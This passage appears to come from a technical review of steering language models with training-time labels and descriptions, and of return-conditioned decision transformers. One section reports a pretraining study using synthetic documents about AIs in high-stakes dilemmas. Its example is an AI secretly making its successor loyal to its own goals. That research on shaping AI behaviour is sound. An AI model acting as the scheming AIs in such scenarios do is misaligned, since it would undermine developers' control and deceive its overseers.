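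The unlabelled phase lets the model perform well without site names. A model that saw site names throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Adding the unlabelled phase raised the average to 56.7, which an ordinary model matched only after training on 50 per cent more data.

The site names still affected the model's output after it had trained on 16 billion tokens without them. On a test of common-sense questions with no worked examples, the model scored 54.7 per cent with no site name, 60.9 per cent after the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the model's writing less toxic. The same address had a smaller effect on an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between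 their figures mean little.

They also replaced every site name with a random string, and the model's benchmark scores improved just as much. Labels that only show which documents belong together seem to be enough for faster learning. But a user can't use a random string to describe a new kind of text when steering the model. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com presumably help because the model can use the meaning of the words in them.

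Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) included quality scores in the earlier comparison, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. Only web addresses sped up training, though topic and format labels steered better. The benefit of addresses appeared only when the test prompts contained five worked examples. MeCo did no better than ordinary training in their tests, though they used different data and test software.

The steering tests used a technique called guidance, which multiplies the probability of each candidate token without the label by

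(probability with the label / probability without it)^γ

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and higher values exaggerate the label's influence. Guidance therefore supplies at run time the kind of adjustable strength that β provides in reinforcement learning. A γ of 2 squares the label's effect on each token, as a β of 0.5 squared it for whole replies. The technique is easy to overdo. With a label for fashion blogs and γ at 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

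GPT-4o graded continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. With γ at 1.5, the topic label raised the average grade from 8.01 to 9.07 on health and from 5.35 to 7.15 on history. Asking for a quality score of 5 raised it less, from 8.20 to 8.69 on health and from 5.36 to 6.45 on history. An ordinary model never trained with such labels reached 7.04 on history under the same treatment, so training with quality scores gave no advantage there.

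This doesn't contradict the strong results with good and bad tags, because the labels carried much less information. The dataset, FineWeb-Edu, contains only pages that scored 3 or more for educational quality, so the model never saw a bad page with a low score. Each score also described a whole document instead of one sentence. In addition, GPT-4o judged coherence, correctness and relevance, which the score didn't measure.

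The follow-up by Fan and colleagues, which found that finer quality scores sped up training, also varied the position and number of labels. Giving the model both an address and a fine score worked no better in the end than giving it just one of them. Labels placed after the text also helped, although of the two quality scores only the coarse one worked there. With the best of these trailing labels, training on 80 billion tokens matched the performance of training on 100 billion without them. A trailing label can't steer the text before it, so these gains come from practice at judging text.

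Developers of large models have since adopted the idea. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an openly released model, describes pretraining with a line before each text that gives the text's type, language, domain and source. The added line is intended to make learning more efficient.

### Changing the default instead

Every method so far needs someone to supply a label at run time, or software to watch for one. Otherwise, the model falls back on its reference distribution. Developers can also change the reference distribution itself by adding text to the training data. They then can't switch the new behaviour on and off with a label, but it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to supply one.

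Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in its stories, articles and papers about AI systems. One model used ordinary web data, and another used the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

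The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining 1,503 used new scenarios, to test whether the effect carried over. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action.

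| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | New scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a far larger effect than removing bad ones, as it had for Maini and colleagues, and the result for new scenarios makes it unlikely that the model had just memorised answers. But choosing between two written options is an easier test than acting well during a long task. The prompts also told the model that it was an AI assistant, and the documents had taught it how AIs behave, so the phrase still worked rather like a control statement, one that every product supplies automatically.

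The effect survived further training on sample conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The average score across seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

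Timing mattered less than it did with the good and bad tags. Adding the documents only in the last 10 per cent of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The documents are ordinary prose, so the model had no unfamiliar tokens to learn first, which may explain some of the difference.

More surprisingly, after the further training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, this is a reason to keep bad text in the training data even when nobody will use a tag to control it.

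## Can a summary of what should happen next steer the text towards it?

To influence what happens in a text, a user has to describe its content, not just ask for "good" text or text from Wikipedia. Models trained on such descriptions follow them, although most of the evidence comes from small models, short texts and requests that resemble the training data.

Here is a short story that could serve as training text:

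> Nadia found a key in the garden. It did not fit the shed or the back door. She showed it to Mr Okafor next door, who had lost it in the spring. He was so pleased that he let her feed his tortoise.

### Making the training pairs

If the description goes after the first sentence, the developer has to choose which part of the remaining text it should cover. Zimmerman, Sahu and Vechtomova (2022), in *Future Sight*, chose the later sentence with the rarest words on average, on the theory that rare words carry more information. Here that would probably be the sentence about the tortoise. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, split each document at its blank lines and described every piece, so each paragraph has its own description.

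A program that copies a sentence word for word needs the least compute of any annotator, and it can't misreport the text. A language model can write a real summary but may get the story wrong. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which labels facts in pretraining documents, combines the two approaches. A large model annotates a small sample, and small models trained on that sample annotate the rest. One of the small models only marks where each fact begins and ends, so its output is always text from the document, whereas a model that wrote the facts out could change them.

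Developers can also test a written description before using it. In *HSS-Synth* (2026), a language model writes an instruction covering a document's genre, length, content and structure. A model then follows the instruction, and the pipeline keeps the instruction only if the result is close enough to the original document. *REER-PT* (2026) searches for annotations that make the real continuation easier to predict. Both tests favour detail, since the surest way to reproduce a document is to put most of it in the description. This may be why HSS-Synth also requires its instructions to be concise.

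The description usually goes in the text, just before the passage it describes. Castillo and colleagues instead feed their features through a separate encoder, a network that converts them into a form the main model can use. Zimmerman and colleagues also use an encoder, so that an author can change the coming event halfway through a story without editing the text already written.

A model trained only on texts with descriptions can come to depend on them, as the experiment with artificial grammars showed. Thankaraj and colleagues therefore leave half of their training texts unchanged.

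Finally, the developer decides whether to train the model to predict the descriptions as well as the text. A model trained to predict them can write its own when the user supplies none. *Introspective X Training* (2026) trains the model to predict descriptions during pretraining but not during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues do much the same, and their method depends on it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of assistant replies makes a model's stories more alike, but if fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict descriptions, the model can still draw on the variety it learned from the web. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this recovered about 85 per cent of the story variety that ordinary fine-tuning had removed.

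### Keywords and plot events

Junxian He and colleagues tested CTRLsum, their keyword-controlled summariser from 2020, by requesting every name in 100 news articles, one at a time. When the name came from the first three sentences, 97.6 per cent of the summaries mentioned it, compared with 61.4 per cent for the same underlying network without keywords. For names from anywhere in the article, the figures were 94.8 and 29.0 per cent.

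Mentioning a name is easy because the model only has to copy a word, but human raters also checked whether the summaries gave accurate information about minor names. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored CTRLsum 4.0 and the uncontrolled network 1.3.

Future Sight gives GPT-2 a whole sentence from later in the story and tells it how many sentences ahead it is. The model was trained on about 290,000 stories from a Reddit forum. Six people then sorted 100 continuations into three groups. Some continuations came from Future Sight with the real later sentence, some from Future Sight with the sentence "The swamp creatures were relentless in their siege", whatever the story was about, and the rest from ordinary GPT-2 with no later sentence.

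When the raters attributed a continuation to the swamp creatures, they were right 91 per cent of the time. But they recognised only 56 per cent of the swamp continuations, so the siege evidently had no visible effect on many of them. They did worse with real later sentences, recognising 44 per cent, and several said they often had to guess between these and ordinary GPT-2.

Zimmerman and colleagues partly blame the stories, some of which are so vague that the chosen sentence was "I found myself, I existed." Another possible reason, based on the information argument, is that a real later sentence usually fits what has already happened, so the model might have written something similar without it. The comparison is also imperfect because the ordinary GPT-2 wasn't trained on the forum's stories, and the raters may have noticed the difference in style.

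### Trelawney

Trelawney, a method from Thankaraj and colleagues, copies later text to an earlier point and leaves the original in place, so the copied words appear twice. The model is not trained to predict the marker that opens the copy, because the marker's position is arbitrary and the model would otherwise learn to interrupt itself at random. It is trained to predict the copied words and the closing marker.

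At run time, the software can insert the opening marker before a goal written by either the user or the model. The model can also write normally, without markers. The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model that had already completed general pretraining.

The simplest test is a path-finding puzzle in which several arms lead out from a central node. The model receives a list of all the connections, the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that end node. Only the first step is difficult, because after that each node leads to just one other, which the model can look up in the list. In ordinary training the model always sees the correct path so far, so it learns to look up the next node but almost nothing about choosing an arm. Its accuracy was 50 per cent with two arms, 20 per cent with five and 5 per cent with twenty, the same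 as picking an arm at random.

Trelawney inserts a later part of the path before the first step. The model can't look this part up from the previous node, so to predict it, the model has to work out which arm leads to the goal. In the second test, the model has to find the strongly connected components of a network, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another by following the arrows. It writes out each step of a standard algorithm and then the answer, and the inserted text is one of the later steps.

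The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The copied stretch came from a fixed position, a random position or, in the second test, the first step at which anything changed. The supplied goals came from the correct solutions.

| Problem | Copied stretch | Ordinary training | Trelawney, no goal | Model's own goal | Supplied goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path, 20 arms, length 5 | Random | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
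| Path, 2 arms, length 10 | Fixed | 50 | 52 | 57 | 100 |
| Path, 2 arms, length 10 | Random | 50 | 50 | 91 | 91 |
| Components, 15 nodes | First change | 27 | 31 | 34 | 47 |
| Components, 15 nodes | Random | 27 | 48 | 51 | 54 |

On the short paths, the model no longer needed a goal. On the long paths, the model trained with a fixed position could use a correct goal but couldn't find one itself, while the model trained with random positions could do both fairly well.

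Training on random steps also gave better results on the components problem, which is surprising because the algorithm often repeats the same state many times, so a random step may contain nothing new. But the more informative goals, those based on first changes, steered better. Supplying a goal added 16 points for the model trained on first changes and only 7 for the model trained on random steps.

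A correct goal didn't always help. A model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed near 50 per cent on the long paths even with a correct goal, while one with 3 billion solved them all without a goal. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, stayed at 5 per cent with twenty arms whether or not it had a goal.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from practice at looking ahead, which a model can also get without control statements. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, using an extra component to predict which nodes would appear later. They never inserted future text. After they removed the extra component, the model solved paths of length 6 and 8 perfectly.

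They also tried several versions of this with 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. On school mathematics, the model that predicted a token drawn at random from the next 32 scored 59.8 per cent, against 67.8 per cent for the one that predicted only the nearest extra token. Predicting a learned summary of everything to come raised the score to 70.5 per cent, slightly below the 71.6 per cent from ordinary training. These models only had to predict the future text, whereas Trelawney also lets the model read it. Still, random copying may be less useful on general text than it was in the puzzles.

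Stories are a more direct test of steering. Thankaraj and colleagues used their method, Trelawney, to train a model on 300,000 simple children's stories with insertions of the form "I want the third sentence from here to be …". Specifying the distance matters because two stories can begin the same way and reach similar sentences at different times. GPT-4 preferred the Trelawney-trained model's story 76.5 per cent of the time, and preferred the story from an ordinary model given eight examples of stories with tagged goals 17.3 per cent of the time. The rest were ties. When the ordinary model received its goals as plain instructions, GPT-4 never preferred its story.

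These are win rates, so they don't measure how often Trelawney reached the goal. The ordinary model was also a weak baseline, since a model of this size trained on children's stories has had little training in following instructions or examples. When no goal was given, GPT-4 slightly preferred the ordinary model, by 45.3 to 40.4 per cent. Trelawney's ability to predict Wikipedia text was almost unchanged.

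One of the published comparisons also shows that a story can contain the requested sentence even when the sentence doesn't fit the plot. The goal was "The goat looked for another way inside but there was none." In the winning story, a thirsty goat can't reach some water up a tree, and then the sentence appears word for word, although the goat hasn't been trying to get inside anything. GPT-4 praised the story for building a coherent narrative around the goal.

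### Detail or convenience

Asking for an exact sentence is demanding, and a user who can supply one has already written part of the text. A summary is easier to supply but leaves more for the model to decide. Suppose someone wants a story like Nadia's, and the model has written only the first sentence. The table gives three possible requests, with invented figures for how often the model would satisfy each by chance.

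| Request | Continuations that fit by chance | Drafts needed without the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It ends happily. | 2 in 5 | 2.5 |
| The key belongs to a neighbour, who rewards her. | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| The third sentence from here is "He was so pleased that he let her feed his tortoise." | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last column gives the average number of drafts a user would have to read to find one that fits. "It ends happily" hardly needs special training, since the user could try again a few times. The model might also satisfy it with a chest of gold, which may not be what the user had in mind. For the most specific summary, trying again is hopeless, so a model that follows the request saves an enormous amount of work, although the user first has to think of details like the tortoise.

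The third request fixes the words of one sentence and leaves the plot open, so it isn't just a more detailed version of the second. "He" could be a grandfather or a vet, and the key might never come up again. The second request settles who owns the key and leaves all the wording to the model. A user who cares about the plot may therefore get better control from a summary than from a fragment, especially if the model treats the fragment as it did the goat's sentence.

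He et al. measured part of this trade-off. They gave CTRLsum different amounts of information from the human-written summary of each news article, then scored how many word pairs its summary shared with the human-written one.

| Information supplied | Overlap in word pairs |
| --- | --- |
| None; a program guesses the keywords | 22.4 |
| Length | 22.6 |
| Names | 26.0 |
| All keywords | 40.4 |

The full list of keywords improves the score far more than anything else, but only someone who had already seen the summary could supply it. The length is easy to choose but barely changes the score.

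A program can get round the problem by turning an easy request into a detailed one. In CTRLsum, the user picks one of five lengths, and the program works out how many keywords a summary of that length usually has and selects that many from the article. On news articles, the correlation between the requested and actual lengths was 0.53. When He and colleagues trained the same network with a simple length code in front of each article, the correlation was −0.02, so the code had almost no effect on length. They suggest that a strong summariser can already predict a suitable length from the article, so the code adds almost no information.

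In Trelawney, goals that the model writes for itself serve a similar purpose for stories. The model then supplies the added detail, so the user may still want to check it before the model writes the rest.

### Descriptions for a whole training set

Language models can now write descriptions for entire pretraining sets. Springer and colleagues used one with 30 billion parameters to tag each paragraph with short descriptions of details such as its topic, location, people and actions. This took about three days on a machine with eight H100 chips, compared with two days to pretrain their largest model on the same kind of machine. But they had to tag the data only once, and the same tags can be used to train models of any size.

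The tags replaced some ordinary text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The largest model with tags averaged 62.3 on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.4 without them. At 1 billion parameters, adding tags only during fine-tuning produced less than half the gain in variety. However, that version also trained the model to predict the tags, which may have reduced the gain.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) produced about a billion instructions for existing web documents. They began with roughly 18 million questions and requests from real users and replaced the specific details with blanks. A search program finds requests that each document could answer. A 3-billion-parameter model then fills in the blanks and marks the passage that contains the answer. At least 80 per cent of every answer must come directly from the document, and another model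 removes instruction-answer pairs that it scores below 4 out of 5.

A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained only on these pairs scored 33.0 per cent on MixEval, a collection of questions from other benchmarks. The same model scored 24.0 when trained on the original documents and 27.1 when trained on a rival set of machine-written questions and answers. The nine-point gap is partly due to format, since a model trained on raw documents has had little practice at answering requests. Patel and colleagues also report that complex requests are hard to match with documents and fill in correctly. This is a problem for users who want tight control, because they would make requests with many conditions.

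### Requests unlike the training descriptions

Neither of these large projects measured how often the output fits a new kind of description written by a user. In the experiments of Springer and colleagues, the model wrote its own tags, and the evaluation considered only the story. In one published example, the tags specify Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein. Mir Hussein appears, but the story opens in "a quiet corner of the world" and the published part never mentions Baghdad. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) calls for tests of whether the generated text follows its plan.

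CTRLsum still provides the best evidence on unfamiliar requests. It was trained on keywords from important sentences, yet it handled minor names almost as well as prominent ones. He et al. also gave it whole questions about an article, although it had never trained on questions. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, it scored 59.6 for overlap with the correct answers. The same network trained on the same summaries without keywords scored 41.7, and a system trained to answer questions scored 94.6. For patents, they started each summary with "the purpose of the present invention is". Human raters found these summaries more relevant than those of the network without keywords (3.7 against 3.0 out of 5) but no more accurate.

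The form of a request still made a large difference. Asking CTRLsum for "a summary focused on" a person worked less well than entering the person's name as a keyword, the format used in its training.

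## How does this compare with asking a decision transformer for a score?

A user can request the score an output should earn instead of describing what it should contain. Researchers have tested such requests mostly in games and on simulated robots, where a program can count the points and compare them with the request. Models that accept these requests, such as the decision transformer, are called return-conditioned models. They learn from records of play much as language models learn from labelled text in conditional training, and most of their known failures have counterparts in text.

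### From a finished game to a requested score

Suppose a simulated robot plays a three-step game and earns 2 points, then none, then 5. The return is the total reward over an episode, here one game, so the robot's return is 7. The return-to-go is the part still to be collected at a given step. A program can fill in that column only after the game is over:

| Step | Return-to-go | State | Action | Reward |
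| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | Beside a coin | Picks it up | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | In a corridor | Walks on | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | Beside a chest | Opens it | 5 |

Chen and colleagues give the network the return-to-go, state and action from each step in turn, so a hindsight label comes before every action. The rewards themselves stay out of the sequence. The network has the same design as GPT and sees only the most recent steps, 30 or 50 of them in the Atari video games. At each state it predicts the action that the recorded player took, and training lowers

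loss = average of −log π(aₜ | R̂ₜ, sₜ, earlier steps)

where R̂ₜ, sₜ and aₜ are the return-to-go, state and action at step t, and π is the model's probability. This is the usual next-token loss, counted only on the actions. If the actions are motor forces instead of button presses, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded forces.

At run time nobody knows the return, so the user supplies a target. The model picks an action, the game returns a reward and a new state, and the software subtracts the reward from the target. If the target is 7 and the first action earns 2, the target for the second action is 5. If the first action earns nothing, the target stays at 7 with one step fewer left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model chooses each action based on the rewards and states so far, rather than writing out a whole plan at the start. The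 target can change after each action, whereas a control statement for text usually stays the same throughout.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method differs from Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning mainly in its network and in how much history the network receives. The transformer itself may not be necessary. *RvS* (2021) put requests for scores and goals into one framework, and its small network took only the current state and the target as input. It still matched the decision transformer on most simulated-robot tasks, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). But Chen and colleagues had found that a longer history helped in their own tests.

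### The results of 2021

Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with CQL, then one of the strongest methods for learning from a fixed set of records. CQL is a value-based method, meaning that it estimates how much reward will follow each action and prefers the action with the highest estimate. On four Atari games, where 100 is the score of a professional player, the results were mixed:

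| Game | Decision transformer | CQL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 1.7 |

On nine sets of records from simulated walking and running robots, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, with 100 for an expert.

Hindsight labels were most useful when the reward came late. In one test, the player had to pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the third. After training on 10,000 games of random moves, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. The return-to-go links the first room directly to the end of the game, whereas CQL has to pass its estimates back one step at a time.

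However, imitating only the successful games worked just as well there (95.1 per cent). On the robot tasks, imitating the best tenth of the records gave an average of 56.7, against 56.1 for the decision transformer. Labels let a model learn something from poor games too, as with the shop's curt reply, and they helped more when there was little data. On Breakout, with only 1 per cent of the available records, imitating the best tenth scored 28.5, roughly a tenth of the decision transformer's score.

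Chen and colleagues also asked the model for a wide range of scores. The requested and achieved scores were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some. On Seaquest, the model could beat the best score in its data. These results were encouraging for control, but in most of these games and simulations, the same action in the same state has nearly the same result every time.

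### When a good score was luck

Suppose a machine has two buttons. The safe button always pays 8. The gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it pays 1 on average. In a file of 1,000 plays, half on each button, the expected counts are:

| Button | Paid 10 | Paid 8 | Paid 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Gamble | 50 | 0 | 450 |

Every play labeled "10" was a gamble, so a perfectly trained model given a target of 10 will always gamble and earn 1 on average. It would have earned 8 with a target of 8.

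The cause is the same formula that applies to labels on text, with the requested return in place of the label. The model therefore imitates the players who got the requested score, regardless of the average score their choice leads to. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula for return-conditioned models with unlimited data, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends it to requests for several returns at once.

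A more modest target doesn't always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gamble in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain both actions equally often, a third of the plays that earned 1 used the losing action. A model given a target of 1 therefore chooses the losing action a third of the time and averages −0.17.

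Asking for the only good outcome doesn't help either. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, every play either wins or loses. Suppose the good button wins nine times in ten and the bad button wins one time in ten, but players pressed the good button in only 100 of 1,000 plays and the bad button in the other 900. Each button then accounts for 90 wins, so a model asked for a win presses the good button only half the time. The label "helpful" still produced so many curt replies for the same reason.

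Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when a return-conditioned model can reliably deliver an outcome. The environment must respond to each action with the same probabilities in the records that reached the outcome as it does overall. The first gamble breaks this condition because it pays out 10 per cent of the time in reality but 100 per cent of the time in the records labelled "10". No way of playing would make it pay out every time, so the model has no suitable behaviour to imitate.

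More data doesn't fix this. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned model did not improve when Paster and colleagues increased its training data from 5 per cent of their dataset to all 5 million moves.

### When the data never reached the score

Even without luck, the data must contain the requested return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues combine the two conditions in one bound, for games where each step pays between 0 and 1:

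requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the largest chance that an action has an unexpected result, α is the share of recorded episodes that reached the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If every action has its expected result, ε is zero and the model achieves the requested return, provided that α is above zero. But if ε is small and episodes reached that return only through rare accidents, α is also small and offsets the small ε, so the model can fail badly even in a slightly random game.

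The bound assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a low α is a problem even in a deterministic game, because good episodes can become rarer very quickly as games get longer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a simple H-step game in which learning the right first move takes about 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, or ten billion for a 20-step game. A value-based method needs far fewer, because it only needs data on each individual move to work out the value of sequences that nobody played.

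For the same reason, return-conditioned models generally can't join the good part of one episode to the good part of another. Suppose every recorded traveller who starts at home walks to the station and takes the wrong train, while every traveller who starts at the office walks to the same station and takes the right one. A value-based method can learn that home leads to the station and that the right train leaves from there. A return-conditioned model has no examples of the label "arrived" for trips that start at home, because none of those travellers arrived.

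Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested coverage with a dot that moves around a plane and should reach a region in the centre. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. In the hardest version, each step in the centre gave 1 point and each step in a ring around it subtracted 1 point. The ring was larger than the centre, so a walk that reached the centre usually spent longer in the ring and ended with a negative total. The return-conditioned models never learned to get a positive score. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the centre, walks that had come close could be identified by their returns, and the models did well.

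Larger tests show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) collects scores from a maze where a simulated four-legged robot has to combine pieces of many routes. The decision transformer scored 4.3, and IQL, a value-based method, scored 71.2. But the decision transformer did better than the value-based methods on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, which had only 25 recorded human demonstrations. The demonstrations were good but covered few situations, which made the simpler of the two value-based methods unstable.

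### Asking for more than anyone achieved

If you ask a decision transformer for a return that nobody in its training data achieved, the data don't determine what it will do. The same is true of a label that the annotator never used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes choosing a target return as a real difficulty, since a low target leads the model to imitate mediocre play and a very high one takes it outside its data.

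The result on Seaquest shows that asking for a score higher than any in the data can work. A network may learn, for example, that higher targets go with longer survival, and extend that pattern a little beyond the data. But training doesn't guarantee this, and a user can't tell from the number alone whether a target is a little ambitious or impossible. The best possible return also changes with the situation. A target of 7 is reasonable at the start of the robot's three-step game but impossible once the robot has missed the chest.

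### Choices that look like evidence

A related failure occurs when a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. For example, a model might be trained on records of a card game that don't show the players' cards. The players could see their own cards and bet high when they were strong, so a high bet in the records is good evidence of a strong hand. If the model bets high by chance, that bet becomes part of its input, and it will play on as if its cards were strong, even though the bet had no connection with them.

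Ortega and colleagues (2021), whom Paster and colleagues cite, call such errors delusions. They arise when a sequence model doesn't distinguish the actions it chose from things it observed. The same confusion can occur in text. The shop's staff write "I have refunded the delivery charge" only after making the refund, so their emails usually go on to give the date when the money will arrive. A model that writes the sentence without making a refund will probably promise a date too.

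The gamble involves much the same mistake, but with the target instead of the action. In the training data, a return of 10 showed how the machine had paid out, but at run time the user chooses the 10, which has no effect on the machine.

### Taking luck out of the label

One fix is to change the labels so that they no longer depend on luck. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, uses one network to sort the recorded episodes into groups. A second network predicts what the environment will do next, and the first is penalized whenever its grouping helps with that prediction. The groups therefore come to reflect what the player did rather than how lucky the player was. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on the new labels.

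With the two buttons, all the gambles would get the label 1, including the 50 that earned 10, and the safe plays would keep the label 8. A request for 8 would still select the safe button. No examples would match a request for 10, so the user could at least see that the data contain no reliable way to earn 10.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their three-action gamble, 2048, and Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The highest possible average was 1 in each game.

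| Game | Return-conditioned model | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful, because the paper's text gives that model's limit as 0.2. ESPER also gave much better control. In 2048, a user could set the model's win rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent by changing the target. However, the method depends on learning how the environment behaves, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable.

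Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the score with a learned code z that summarises the rest of the episode. Training requires that

I(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and I(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

The code must add no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide, but it can still indicate which actions the player will take. At run time, the software draws many codes, estimates the average return for each and gives the model the one with the highest estimate. The user no longer has to choose a target return, but can't ask for a particular one either.

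Yang and colleagues call a model consistent if its average return under a code equals the estimate for that code. They prove that, with perfect training, their method is consistent for every code that occurs in the data. In a two-button test like the one with equal numbers of wins, the return-conditioned model favored neither button, while their method came close to the best possible score.

They also tested a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake and sometimes slips sideways. When the recorded play was fairly good, all the methods performed about equally well. When most of the recorded moves were random, the decision transformer did little better than plain imitation, but their method still performed reasonably well. They acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the problem of joining parts of different episodes.

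### Does the achieved score follow the request?

A model can also fail by ignoring the requested score. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) attributes this to the decision transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much each token affects the prediction and gives very little weight to the return tokens.

Yang and Zhang asked for scores from the lowest to the highest on the benchmark's scale, ran each request 30 times and calculated the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between the requested and achieved scores. The table gives the average gap over nine sets of records and the total of the best scores over the same nine. QT and QCS are decision transformers that also use value estimates to seek high rewards.

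| Method | Gap between request and result | Total of best scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision transformer | 21.39 | 685.4 |
| QT | 34.22 | 808.6 |
| QCS | 32.81 | 812.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.01 | 856.9 |

QT and QCS play better than the decision transformer but are worse at achieving a requested score, because they tend toward high rewards whatever the target is. A developer who compared only their best scores would conclude they were improvements.

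Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, uses a critic, a network that estimates the value of an action. During training, the software slightly raises or lowers the target and penalises the model if the critic's estimate for the model's action moves in the opposite direction. Yang and Zhang also train the critic on actions chosen under raised targets, and they add a small layer that helps the model use the return tokens. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, an extremely high target makes the model choose the action with the highest estimated value, so asking for too much should no longer lead to arbitrary behaviour.

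However, the gap in the table depends both on whether the model responds to the request and on how high it can score at all. For the records of medium-quality play by HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the decision transformer's best score was 42.6. If the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that scored 42.6 every time would have a gap of about 29.8. A model that matched every request up to 42.6 and scored 42.6 on higher ones would still have a gap of 25.1. The decision transformer's measured gap was 29.2, so the requests had little effect on its score. Q-ALIGN DT's best score was 65.3. Matching every request up to that limit would give a gap of 11.8, and its measured gap was 12.4.

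The same calculation may explain why Chen and colleagues saw an almost perfect match on HalfCheetah in 2021. They plotted a different set of records, and the highest scores they requested were only a little above what the model could achieve. For those records, a model whose scores didn't depend on the request would have a gap of about 32 on Yang and Zhang's scale, and one whose scores followed the request would have a gap of about 29. The decision transformer's gap was 30.9, which hardly distinguishes the two.

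Yang and Zhang also tested using the target score to set the robot's running speed, a task the model had never trained on. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142.3 and the decision transformer scored −764.6 (higher is better). All these tests used simulators in which chance plays little part, so they don't show whether the method also prevents the failures due to luck.

### Numbers that add little information

Recommendation is a harder case because a person's viewing history can already be used to predict a lot about how they will rate things. Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, trained a decision transformer to predict the genre of the next title in users' histories. The return was the total of the user's next 20 ratings. On MovieLens films, setting all 20 return tokens in the model's context to a high rather than a low target raised the share of crime films by 23.6 percentage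 points. Changing only the current return token in the same way raised it by 1.8 points.

A big change in output doesn't show that users would be happier. Wang also looked at ratings in cases where the model's top prediction matched the genre the user had actually chosen. When only the current target changed, those ratings rose by 0.004 stars. The experiment used old records and recommended nothing to anyone, so it can't rule out a benefit, but it provides no sign of one.

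On MyAnimeList, a site for rating Japanese animation, even replacing all 20 tokens had almost no effect. The information argument may explain this. A simple network could predict 75.5 per cent of the variation in the return from the user's history alone, compared with 50.5 per cent on MovieLens. The model predicted the genre no better with correct return tokens than without them, so using them could do little to improve its predictions in training. This explanation is tentative because there are only two datasets, and Wang presents the effect sizes as descriptive.

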